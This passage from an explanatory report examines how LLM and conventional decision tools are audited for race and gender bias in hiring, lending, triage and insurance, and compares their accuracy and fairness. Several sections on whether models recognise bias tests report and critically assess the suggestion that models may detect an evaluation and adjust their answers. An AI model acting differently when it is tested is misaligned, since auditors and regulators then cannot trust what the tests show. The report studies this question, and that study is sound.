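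But the copies still mention rugby. The chances remain 36% with it and 24% without, and an employer who hires the 300 top scorers will again take 48% of group a and 12% of group b. Swapping names in training removes unequal treatment by name but does not change the difference in group results. A vendor could use it to pass a correspondence audit without reducing the gap in hiring rates.

Changing how much each example counts works better here. The employer could give the 100 hired applicants from group b a weight of 1.5 and the 200 from group a a weight of 0.75, then adjust the weights of the rejections so that each group still adds up to 500. Each group then has 150 weighted hires. Among CVs that mention rugby, 120 weighted hires are from group a and 30 are from group b, which is 150 out of 500, or 30%. Among the other CVs, 30 are from group a and 120 are from group b, which is also 30%.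 Rugby no longer predicts the decision, and the employer doesn't need to identify it as a proxy beforehand.

The employer needs the group labels to compute these weights, so deleting the labels at the start would have made this fix impossible. The method also relies on the groups being equally qualified. If they aren't, it will train the model to ignore some real differences. The employer can only find out whether they are with a sound measure of job performance.

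Swapping experiments have mostly changed pronouns rather than names, and the one on the Pythia models did not test hiring decisions. Sun and colleagues' results point to a different remedy. When they made the smaller Llama 3 model represent "black" and "white" as races, the stereotyped share in their word task fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. They also tried changing the weights with LoRA, and conclude that making a model more aware of race can work better than training it to forget.

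The two approaches conflict less than they seem to because they suit different tasks. Sun and colleagues wanted the model to recognise a loaded question and answer it with care. A model that scores applications needs to give the same score whatever the applicant's name, so recognising race doesn't help if the model then raises the score because of it. The 38.5% result with names suggests that awareness of race can lead a model to overcorrect in this way.

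Whichever method the employer uses, it should test the retrained model on names that were not in the training examples, since the model may have learned to ignore only the names in those examples. The employer should then use the model to rank a set of past applicants and compare how many from each group reach the top 300, because that comparison would show any effect of the rugby club.

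## How far bias audits of LLMs can be trusted

Published audits of LLMs contradict one another. Of the eight earlier audits listed in *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), two found that models favoured women and ethnic minorities, four found that models disadvantaged them, and two found some of each. Even audits of the same model, GPT-3.5, gave conflicting results. A later audit of five current models found no reliable effect of race or gender. Differences between generations of models explain part of the disagreement, as the fourteen-model hiring audit showed. Another part comes from choices auditors make before a model reads any application.

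### Choices that change the result

An auditor has to signal the applicant's group. Most use a name, which is realistic but weak, because it also suggests class and nationality and the model may not link it to the group. Others state the group directly, in a line such as "Ethnicity: Black". This makes the group clear, but few real applications contain such a line. Dialect can reveal prejudice that a stated label does not.

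Audits can also mislead when models don't recognise the comparison group. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) signalled applicants' ethnicity with names, memberships and languages, then checked whether four models could identify it. The models identified Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants at least 98.5% of the time. They identified White applicants only 8% of the time, and mostly answered that they couldn't tell. A "Black–White gap" in an audit like this is therefore a gap between applicants whose ethnicity the model recognises and applicants whose ethnicity it usually doesn't.

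The form of the question can also change which group the models favour. Lukk wrote 600 requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, modelled on appeals on the fundraising site GoFundMe, and put them to 14 models in several ways. When the models rated one request at a time from 1 to 5, Asian applicants scored 0.05 points higher than White applicants, and Black applicants 0.09 points higher. When the models ranked several requests together, Asian applicants came 0.067 places behind White applicants, and Black applicants came out about level with them. Both gaps for Asian applicants are tiny, with the ranking gap equal to losing one place in about every fifteen rankings.

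Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among the requests. When the requests differed only in the applicants' names, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. When each request described a different situation, which made the comparison of names less obvious, equal splits almost disappeared. The average gap between White applicants and the other groups rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests that models may recognise the obvious version as a bias test and adjust their answers.

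That increase is weaker evidence than it looks because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so random variation can only raise the average. There is no random variation when a model splits the money equally, but there is a lot when it weighs different stories against each other. Some of the $121 would probably appear even if the models ignored the names.

### An audit of hiring, lending and triage

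Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether Lukk's reversal would appear in decisions that regulators care about. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. For each of hiring, lending and medical triage, they took 12 fictitious files without names and put each of 40 names on every file, so no group had better files than another.

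The models rated each file from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, and ranked files in sets of four, with ties allowed. Some sets contained the same file under four names. In the disguised sets, the files differed in quality, and the researchers rotated the names so that each group appeared equally often at each quality level and list position.

Vohra and Ravikiran made 36 comparisons, covering Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against White applicants, and women against men, for three kinds of decision and three forms of question. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two "significant" results in 36, so they used a standard correction for multiple tests. No difference remained significant after the correction. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the rate for Black applicants was 0.2 percentage points lower than for White applicants, a difference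 well within chance. The main test, chosen before they collected any data, was whether Black job applicants did better when the models rated applicants than when they ranked them. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

This verdict depends on the correction for multiple comparisons. Black loan applicants scored 0.045 points higher than White ones, with a confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.074, which implies a p-value of about 0.0025. That would be significant in an audit with one comparison, but with 36, a result needs a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 36, or 0.0014, to be significant without support from other results. Hiring ratings were also higher for Black applicants, by 0.047 points. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that their data fit a small, consistent advantage for Black applicants in ratings, about half the size of the one Lukk found.

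### Checking that a null result means something

An audit can find no effect because there is none or because it could not have detected one. One way to tell is to insert a disparity of known size and check whether the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with the triage rankings, using the same analysis as before. It estimated an inserted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, both clearly above zero. It estimated one of 0.10 as 0.08, but with an interval from −0.07 to 0.22, which includes zero. The analysis detected the two larger disparities, but these tests don't show that it can detect disparities as small as those in dispute.

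An equivalence test is more useful here. The researcher first picks a margin, the smallest effect worth worrying about, and then asks whether the data rule out anything larger. The data do so, at the 5% level, if

|estimate| + 1.645 × standard error < margin

Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from Lukk's published effects, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 places in a ranking. Their first set of hiring rankings was so small that it could rule out only gaps above 0.174 places. They then collected another 12,000 ranked positions, which brought the estimated gap to 0.008 places and the standard error to 0.027. The upper bound on the gap is now 0.008 + 1.645 × 0.027 = 0.052 places, which is below the 0.067 margin. For hiring ratings the bound is 0.084 points, just below the 0.090 margin. Collecting more data after seeing a result can distort a test, but they disclosed the addition and had fixed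 the margin beforehand.

Using rankings, the audit could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 places in triage. It could therefore miss a gap of the size that Lukk reported in either area.

The same project also nearly produced a false finding of serious discrimination. In a side test with reworded instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than White applicants, far more than any other gap in the audit. But the test's schedule had accidentally assigned the Black names to weaker files. When the comparison used the same files, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points.

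The null result also covers only names, not dialect or stated labels, and it rests on a dozen synthetic files for each kind of decision. The researchers switched off reasoning in most models. When they switched it on for two of them, the gap in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, so leaving it off probably did not hide a bias. They also ran Lukk's charity requests through their five models, and the results leaned the same way as Lukk's but could have been due to chance. Charity requests may elicit a bias that loan files do not.

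### Whether models recognise a test

Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests and asked what the request had been for. When the models answered in their own words, they described 89% of the sets with one file under four names as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of the disguised sets. When the question was multiple choice and "a test of fairness" was an option, they picked it for 70% of the disguised sets. They also picked it for 74% of similar sets with no difference in race or gender, so the option itself evidently suggested the answer.

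A model may recognise a bias test without changing its behaviour. Lukk found that models rarely split the money equally when the requests differed in what had caused the need, and so thought the equal splits were specific to race and gender. But the cause of someone's need is a reason to give them more or less. Vohra and Ravikiran used a better control, files that were identical except for a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models tied the files in every such set, as they did in every set that differed only in race, but they also called 89% of the hobby and neighbourhood sets bias tests. They may have tied the files because they recognised a test or because the files were otherwise identical.

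Showing a model identical files side by side reveals almost nothing about how it ranks real applicants, who always differ. Audits that show one application at a time are less prone to this problem. When asked to answer in their own words, the models did not describe any of the files shown one at a time as a bias test.

### The order of candidates

In the disguised sets, being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or gender on the same rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between these two effects could be due to chance, so listing order mattered about as much as race or gender, and perhaps more.

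Other audits found larger order effects, some favouring the first option and some the second. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between two people for benefits such as a promotion or a mortgage. The models picked the person listed first 57.2% of the time. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on pairs of CVs in which one candidate was better qualified. All four picked the better candidate more often when that candidate's CV came second. When it came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the better candidate less than half the time.

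Auditors have to run the comparison in every order, because they cannot correct for order by assuming that early or late candidates do better. Order can also create group differences in real use. If an employer lists applicants by surname or application time, and one group tends to appear near the top, that group will gain or lose from its position. Swapping names on a fixed list would not reveal this effect.

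### Audits that do find effects

#### Choosing between two people

Rozado had models choose between a man and a woman based on documents such as references or loan applications. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the genders swapped. In 23,983 decisions about benefits, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. If an employer promoted one person from each such pair at the same rate, the men's selection rate would be 0.77 of the women's, below the four-fifths threshold. Ethnicity had an extremely small effect, which disappeared when Rozado removed the line stating ethnicity and left only the names.

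The order effect can't easily explain the gender gap, because women would have had to come first in about 94% of the pairs. That is implausible when every pair also appears with the genders swapped. The models also don't simply tend to name women, since they picked men slightly more often (51.3%) when the chosen person would be laid off, evicted or deported.

Because the design forces a choice, a model that rates two people almost equally still has to pick one, so a slight preference can decide the outcome. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties and found no gender effect. These results are compatible, and an employer should give more weight to whichever design is closer to its own process.

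#### Emergency patients

Researchers at the Mount Sinai hospital group in New York gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that every model sometimes changed its recommendations even though the clinical details were identical. An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), used 500 invented cases with 23 labels such as "Black", "unhoused" or "high income", and a version of each case with no label. GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend a mental-health assessment for an unhoused patient than for the same patient without a label. Effects on urgency were far smaller, with increases of less than two percentage points across all the models.

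The stated labels could explain part of this. A doctor who reads "bisexual" in a note about chest pain may assume it was included for a reason, and a model may also treat it as relevant. Homelessness can also be relevant to a patient's mental health. A comparison with an unlabelled patient therefore does not separate prejudice from a reasonable response to unusual information.

The results on income are harder to explain this way, because both versions carried a label. The models more often recommended advanced scans such as CT or MRI for high-income patients and no further tests for low-income patients with the same symptoms.

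Some of the differences in the earlier version could also be due to chance. Nine models, 23 labels and four questions make 828 comparisons, of which about 41 would look significant at the 5% level even if labels had no effect. However, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the patterns in the published study remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The models in the earlier version date from 2024 or before, so its percentages are weak evidence about current models.

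#### Pay

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) asked models whether they would hire a candidate, how qualified the candidate was, and what pay they would offer. Across all the models, they were 14.46% more likely to hire women than men with the same CV, and they usually rated women as more qualified. Yet most models offered women less pay. The gap averaged under three cents on the dollar across all industries.

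The study asked the three questions separately, so a model never hired someone and then set that person's pay. Another weakness is that its bias score is based on one minus the p-value of a test, a quantity that gets closer to 1 as the sample grows, even if the gap stays tiny. The models, which include GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are several generations old.

Keita and colleagues found that five models estimated higher salaries, on average, for men than for women with the same CV. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. Each model estimated a salary for every version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82% across the ten combinations of model and role.

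But the male and female versions differed in wording as well as name, with descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Keita and colleagues therefore combined male and female names with both kinds of wording in 300 of the CVs. The table shows the percentage by which the male version raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate, with "n.s." again marking results that could be chance.

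| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | "Male" wording | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 n.s. | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |

The design therefore explains much but not all of the original gap. With the wording held fixed, a man's name and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models. For the senior role, they raised it only in Llama.

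The part of the gap due to wording still matters to applicants. If men and women describe themselves differently, a model that favors "decisive" over "empathetic" will produce unequal results even if it treats every name alike.

Keita and colleagues did not test the models' hiring decisions, but the results of Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that a model can favour women when hiring and men when setting pay. One possible reason is that asking a model to set a salary resembles asking it to predict one, and the training text reflects a world in which women earn less. Developers may also have put more effort into correcting hiring decisions. Neither pay study tested these explanations.

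#### Insurance claims

*Beyond the Binary* (Huang, Shamim and colleagues, July 2026) audited six models on 1,388 vehicle insurance claims. Each model assessed 16 versions of every claim, which differed in the gender given on the form (male, female, non-binary or "not specified"), whether the form included a name, and whether it came with a written account of the accident. This produced 133,248 assessments.

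When the six models had all the information, none treated men and women differently, so all would have passed a standard audit. But in other versions of the form, three showed gaps involving claimants who were non-binary or had not specified a gender. GPT-4o assigned $128 to $288 more to claimants who had not specified a gender when the form included a name. Without the name, that gap disappeared and the model favoured non-binary claimants over men.

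A preference that changes when a name is removed is probably not a stable bias for or against a group, and may be a response to an unusual combination of fields. It would still change what people are paid, and an insurer could miss it by testing a different form from the one it uses. Three of the six models showed no gaps in any version, and GPT-5 showed one significant gap, compared with seven for GPT-4o.

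### A random tool would pass

A tool that decides at random passes an equal-treatment audit as easily as it passes a comparison of selection rates. If it tosses a coin for each application in 10,000 pairs that differ only in the name, it will advance only one group's applicant in about 2,500 pairs and only the other group's in about 2,500, so the callback gap will be close to zero. The audit would reveal the randomness only if the auditor also reported the roughly 5,000 pairs in which the two applications received different decisions.

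Testing whether a tool picks good candidates usually requires records of how people performed. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this without such records. They took a CV and a job description and had an LLM add or remove one to three relevant qualifications, so that one version was better by construction. They also made pairs that listed the same qualifications in different words. A good screener should choose the better candidate when the qualifications differ and decline to choose when they are the same.

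The table shows nine models' results for software engineering jobs, based on real CVs posted online. The column for worse candidates shows what is left after subtracting the other two outcomes.

| Model | Chose the better candidate | Declined to choose | Chose the worse candidate | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 21% | 13% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 57% | 0% | 98% |
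| Gemma 3 12B | 81% | 18% | 1% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90% | 9% | 1% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70% | 30% | 0% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 13% | 0% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92% | 8% | 0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 83% | 17% | 0% | 98% |

The nine models tested did far better than chance. Apart from the smallest, they hardly ever preferred the worse candidate, and most of their errors were cases where they declined to choose. But all nine date from 2025 or earlier, and the test is easier than real hiring, where one candidate rarely has all of another's qualifications and more. On CVs written by LLMs, the models did worst when the candidates differed by a single qualification. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose correctly about 90% of the time, compared with 99% when three qualifications differed.

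Accuracy, like measured bias, depends on the form of the question. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from CVs for 14 jobs. When asked for a score out of 100, every model gave the weaker CVs lower scores for at least 13 of the jobs. When asked to answer only "shortlist" or "reject", Nemotron-3-Ultra shortlisted the weaker CVs less often for only two jobs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for twelve. MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score for a software engineer from 72.0 to 59.5 but still shortlisted the candidate every time.

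This weakens yes-or-no audits, including the one of fourteen models. If a model gives the same answer after a candidate loses three required skills, getting the same answer after a change of name is weak evidence that the model is fair. Roy and colleagues used scores when they tested Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes. They found no overall effect, but they did find individual cases in which the same CV scored 55 with one surname and 78 with another. They selected these examples afterwards from a large number of results, and some went the other way, so the examples are evidence of instability more than of caste bias.

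An accurate model can also be unstable in other ways. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) varied how CVs presented the same abilities. Among small open models, those that judged competence better were not reliably more stable. Two simple keyword-matching programs changed their decisions in 4.0% and 5.2% of cases, much less often than the LLMs, but this doesn't mean they screen well.

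In Castleman and colleagues' tests, group signals had their effect when candidates were equally qualified. When one candidate was better qualified, the models' mistakes favoured each group at similar rates. When the candidates were equal and the CVs signalled race and gender openly, for example through an award from a professional association, the models wrongly picked White men 14% of the time and members of the other groups 24% of the time on average. When the models had to choose, they selected White men least often, although GPT-5 selected the groups almost equally often.

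In these tests, race and gender worked mainly as tie-breakers. That could matter a great deal for a job with hundreds of similar applicants, because the way near-ties are broken decides who gets the last places on the shortlist. An employer whose tool must return a strict ranking should therefore test it on applicants of similar quality, forbid ties, and rotate the order in which applicants are listed.

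## LLMs compared with conventional models on the same cases

When conventional models and prompted LLMs work from the same table of data, the conventional models have usually been more accurate and have had smaller gaps between groups. Fine-tuning an LLM on the whole table brings it roughly level with conventional models. An LLM is more likely to have an advantage when the case file includes letters or notes that the table leaves out, but there is little evidence on this so far, and notes can reflect their writers' prejudice.

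### The record of conventional tools

Conventional tools have also caused serious unfairness. US health systems use prediction tools to decide which patients with complex needs should get extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a typical one that affected millions of patients, and cites industry estimates that health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

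The tool predicted each patient's health-care costs and treated them as a measure of need. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one receives $10,000 of care a year and the other, who has more trouble getting appointments, receives $7,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second as less in need. Because Black patients had less access to care, their care cost less, so at any given score they were considerably sicker than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

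According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers to have the algorithm predict a combination of costs and the number of active chronic conditions, instead of costs alone. This reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure. A hospital that fine-tuned an LLM to predict costs would have had the same problem and needed the same change.

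The best-known failure of a hiring tool also came from past records. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, cite a 2018 Reuters report on an Amazon tool for ranking CVs. The tool had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and Amazon scrapped it.

Replacing a simple conventional model with a more accurate one can widen differences between groups. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, predicted defaults on US mortgages with traditional statistical models and with machine learning. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch. The researchers attributed most of the change to the new models' greater flexibility in fitting the data, and less of it to other borrower details acting as proxies for race.

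#### Four million job applications

The largest study of a hiring tool in actual use, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), covers about 4.2 million applications made to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company pymetrics screened all the applicants using online games. The researchers obtained the data under an agreement that gave the company no veto over their findings.

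Applicants play 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model recommends anyone who scores above 0.5, which is 58% of applicants for the average position. Employers are likely to reject the rest without looking at them.

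Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, which is above four-fifths. But the EEOC's guidelines apply to each job, and combining jobs can hide gaps that run in opposite directions. If two jobs have the same number of applicants from each group, and one selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B while the other does the reverse, each job has an impact ratio of 0.67 but the combined rates are equal.

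Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, correcting for the large number of tests. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, which received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. They found adverse impact against Asian applicants in 5.3% of positions, which received 14.7% of all applications from Asian applicants. These disparities occurred even though the games show no names or CVs and pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model before using it.

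Only about 40% of applicants stated their race. The researchers also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they could not tell whether the models were valid or whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well.

#### Rejection everywhere

When many employers use one vendor, their decisions can become correlated. pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a person who applies for several jobs in that time is assessed on the same results for each. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3% (0.418⁴). Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate for a more exact calculation, and also found more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce. Even among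 people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten.

The shared vendor may not fully explain the repeated rejections. Competent, independent screeners would also reject many of the same people, because some applicants are weaker than others. Bommasani and colleagues offer a comparison with a field experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejections in that experiment were as common as chance would predict. However, the researchers had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, so the companies had no weak applicants to agree on. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a shared vendor from ordinary agreement about who is qualified.

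A simulation gives better evidence that other models could have recommended the rejected applicants. The company ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But an applicant choosing among plausible jobs would need to apply for 25 to reduce the risk of being rejected from all of them to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Employers that send CVs to the same LLM could create a similar problem, though these data are not enough to estimate its size.

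### The same tables, with and without an LLM

In April 2026, Li and colleagues made the fullest direct comparison, using three public datasets. Adult, drawn from US census records, is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS is used to predict reoffending, and Credit is used to predict whether customers will default on payments. Each dataset has two group comparisons, for six tasks in all.

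The table shows results before any attempt to correct for bias. The conventional figures are averages over four types of model, including logistic regression and a small neural network. The LLM is GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, used zero-shot. The true-positive gaps are in percentage points.

| Task | Accuracy, conventional | Accuracy, LLM | True-positive gap, conventional | True-positive gap, LLM |
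|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 84.9% | 76.8% | 9.6 | 17.9 |
| Income, by race | 84.9% | 76.7% | 7.7 | 16.1 |
| Reoffending, by sex | 64.6% | 64.2% | 22.1 | 14.9 |
| Reoffending, by race | 64.6% | 64.3% | 23.6 | 77.8 |
| Default, by sex | 81.3% | 77.9% | 1.1 | 19.4 |
| Default, by age | 81.3% | 77.9% | 3.0 | 2.3 |

The conventional models were more accurate on all six tasks and had the smaller gap between groups on four. In predicting reoffending, the share of non-reoffenders that GPT-4o-mini correctly identified differed by 78 percentage points between racial groups. Its accuracy on this task was almost the same as that of the conventional models, so a court that compared only accuracy would have seen no reason to prefer either.

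Li and colleagues then tried eight ways of reducing bias for each type of model. The conventional methods alter the training data, the training procedure or the finished predictions. The LLM methods choose which 16 solved cases go into the prompt. With these methods in place, the conventional models' gaps were still 48% to 60% smaller than the LLMs', depending on the measure. The conventional models were also more accurate, at about 76% compared with 69%.

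Much of that difference in fairness comes from a single task, the comparison of reoffending by race. Without it, the conventional models' gaps would still be clearly smaller than the LLMs', but by 29% to 35% rather than about half.

#### Newer LLMs

GPT-4o-mini poorly represents the models a bank could use now. Li and colleagues also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, but only on the income data. Conventional models were significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. Developers have since released much stronger models, but nobody has repeated the comparison with them.

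GPT-5's results suggest that a better LLM is not necessarily a fairer one. Used zero-shot, it predicted income with 83.3% accuracy, close to the conventional models' 84.9%. But its gap in true-positive rates between men and women was 31.6 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for GPT-4o-mini.

The choice of solved cases made a large difference. One method filled the prompt with 16 cases of women who earned more than $50,000, chosen by searching for examples that gave accurate and even results. This reduced GPT-5's gap to 7.4 points, with 82.7% accuracy. A conventional method that weakens the link between sex and income in the training data left a gap of 2.8 points, with 84.5% accuracy. This comparison is more useful than an average over eight methods of uneven quality, because an organisation would choose the best method available.

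All three datasets are short tables with no free text, which suits conventional models. The LLMs did worse even though their training text may have included some of the answers.

### Why earlier tests favoured LLMs

Several earlier studies reported that well-chosen examples in the prompt could make an LLM both accurate and fair. Li and colleagues noticed that these studies used balanced test sets, with equal numbers of people from each group and equal numbers with each outcome. Real data are rarely balanced. In the income data, for example, high earners are much more common among men.

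Balancing a test set can make a selection-rate gap disappear without any change to the tool. Suppose that, for both men and women, a tool correctly identifies 80% of high earners and wrongly labels 10% of everyone else as high earners. If half of each sex in the test set are high earners, the tool selects 45% of men and 45% of women. If 30% of men and 10% of women are high earners, the same tool selects 31% of men and 17% of women, a gap of 14 points.

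Li and colleagues ran the LLM methods on 512 balanced cases and 512 cases drawn at random. The selection-rate gap was 138% larger on the random cases, which is the kind of change expected from the arithmetic. The true-positive gap was larger too, by 50%, which is more surprising because that measure is calculated only from people who really are high earners and shouldn't depend on how many there are.

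Chance probably explains much of the second increase. The whole increase came from the comparison by race, where the true-positive gap rose from 7.6 points to 16.2 on the random cases. The gap between men and women fell slightly, from 8.6 points to 8.0. A random sample of 512 people contains few high earners from racial minorities, so a handful of errors can produce a large gap. As in Lukk's audit, chance can also raise the average because the direction of each gap is ignored.

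The test used only LLMs, but balanced data would also make a conventional model's selection-rate gap look smaller. A bank should therefore be suspicious of any comparison of an LLM's results on balanced data with a scorecard's results on real applicants.

### Fine-tuning on the whole table

A prompt with 16 solved cases gives the LLM far less information than a conventional model gets from tens of thousands of rows, but fine-tuning removes that disadvantage.

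*Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (Liu, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison early on, using GPT-3.5. On the income data, zero-shot GPT-3.5 had a true-positive rate 48 points higher for men than for women. Deleting the sex column reduced the gap to 27 points, but the family-relationship column remained and could identify someone as a husband or wife. On a German credit dataset, GPT-3.5 classified almost everyone as a good risk, so its gaps were near zero, while its accuracy was near 50%.

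After fine-tuning on all the training data, the LLM's gap for income fell to 7 points, compared with 12 for a small neural network. According to the paper's abstract, LLMs still had larger gaps than conventional models after fine-tuning, but according to its results section, the gaps were comparable and sometimes significantly smaller.

Li and colleagues reached a similar result with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Fine-tuning, combined with methods that first adjust the training data, cut the gaps by 42% to 54% compared with prompting. The fine-tuned models had smaller average gaps than the conventional ones in 11 of 18 comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant. On accuracy and related measures, the fine-tuned models were significantly better in 9 of 24 comparisons.

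The lack of significant differences does not show that the two approaches are equally fair. For each setting, Li and colleagues split the data into training and test cases only once and ran the fine-tuned model three times on the same test cases. These runs give little evidence of how a model fine-tuned on a different sample would behave.

Fine-tuning on unadjusted data can also leave severe bias in place. On the reoffending data, GPT-4o-mini's gap by race fell only from 78 points to 62, even though its accuracy rose to 67.5%, higher than the conventional models'. When Li and colleagues first weakened the link between race and reoffending in the training data, the gap dropped to 5 points. The same adjustment works on a conventional model, so a bank with a large table and no free text gains little from an LLM and loses weights that an analyst can read.

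### When there are few past cases

A small organisation may not have enough records to train a conventional model well. In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, Bigan and Dufour (2026) compared LLMs with conventional models using data on patients with sepsis, gastric cancer and acute leukaemia. They chose datasets published after the LLMs' training text ended, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes. With fewer than 50 patients to learn from, GPT-4o and a Llama model predicted outcomes better on average than the conventional models. Telling the LLMs what the numbers meant was important because it let them use medical knowledge from their training text.

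Bigan and Dufour work for TinyPred, a company whose name suggests an interest in prediction from small datasets, and they compared accuracy rather than gaps between groups. An organisation with 50 past cases would struggle to measure those gaps anyway. If 10 of the 50 people belong to a minority and 4 of those 10 are deserving cases, changing the decision on one of the 4 moves the group's true-positive rate by 25 percentage points. The LLM may be more accurate here, but the organisation would have to take its fairness largely on trust or test it on altered copies of cases.

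### A vendor tests its own model

Anzenberg and colleagues compared nine LLMs with Match Score, a hiring model trained on past hiring data. All four researchers work for Eightfold, which makes Match Score, so they had a commercial interest in the result. They also chose the data, the prompt and the cut-offs.

The researchers used roughly 10,000 real candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024, and counted a candidate as successful if they reached a stage such as an on-site interview or an offer. Software removed names and other personal details from the CVs before any model scored them. Match Score was more accurate, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.77 for the best LLMs. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen successful candidate a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

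Each tool then selected the candidates who scored at or above its own median. Match Score's lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.957. The LLMs' lowest ratios ranged from 0.640 for o3-mini to 0.809 for DeepSeek R1, the only LLM above four-fifths (0.8). The LLMs' impact ratios were much higher for sex than for race, and GPT-4o selected men and women at almost the same rate.

GPT-4o's minimum ratio across seven racial groups, 0.774, can give the wrong impression of where the differences lie. It compares Native American candidates, 59.3% of whom GPT-4o selected, with Asian candidates, 76.6% of whom it selected. GPT-4o selected Black and white candidates at similar rates, 65.9% and 68.5%. The published rates don't show how often candidates in each group went on to succeed, so it's unclear whether GPT-4o overrated Asian candidates or Match Score underrated them.

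The accuracy result may also be flawed. If recruiters saw Match Scores when they decided whom to interview, their decisions would partly follow the scores, and Match Score would appear more accurate than it was. The comparison was also between a model trained for the task and LLMs that were given no examples of the employers' past decisions. All of the LLMs date from 2025 or earlier. Li and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning could have closed much of the gap in accuracy.

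Although the LLMs were not given names, they selected candidates from different racial groups at quite different rates. An audit that only swaps names would not have detected whatever in the CVs' work histories, skills or wording caused this.

### Adding caseworkers' notes

An LLM can read the warehouse worker's letter about the hospital stay, a letter the bank's scorecard does not use. Very few studies have tested whether this kind of information makes decisions fairer. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026) tested this with records from a charity that works with people living on the streets.

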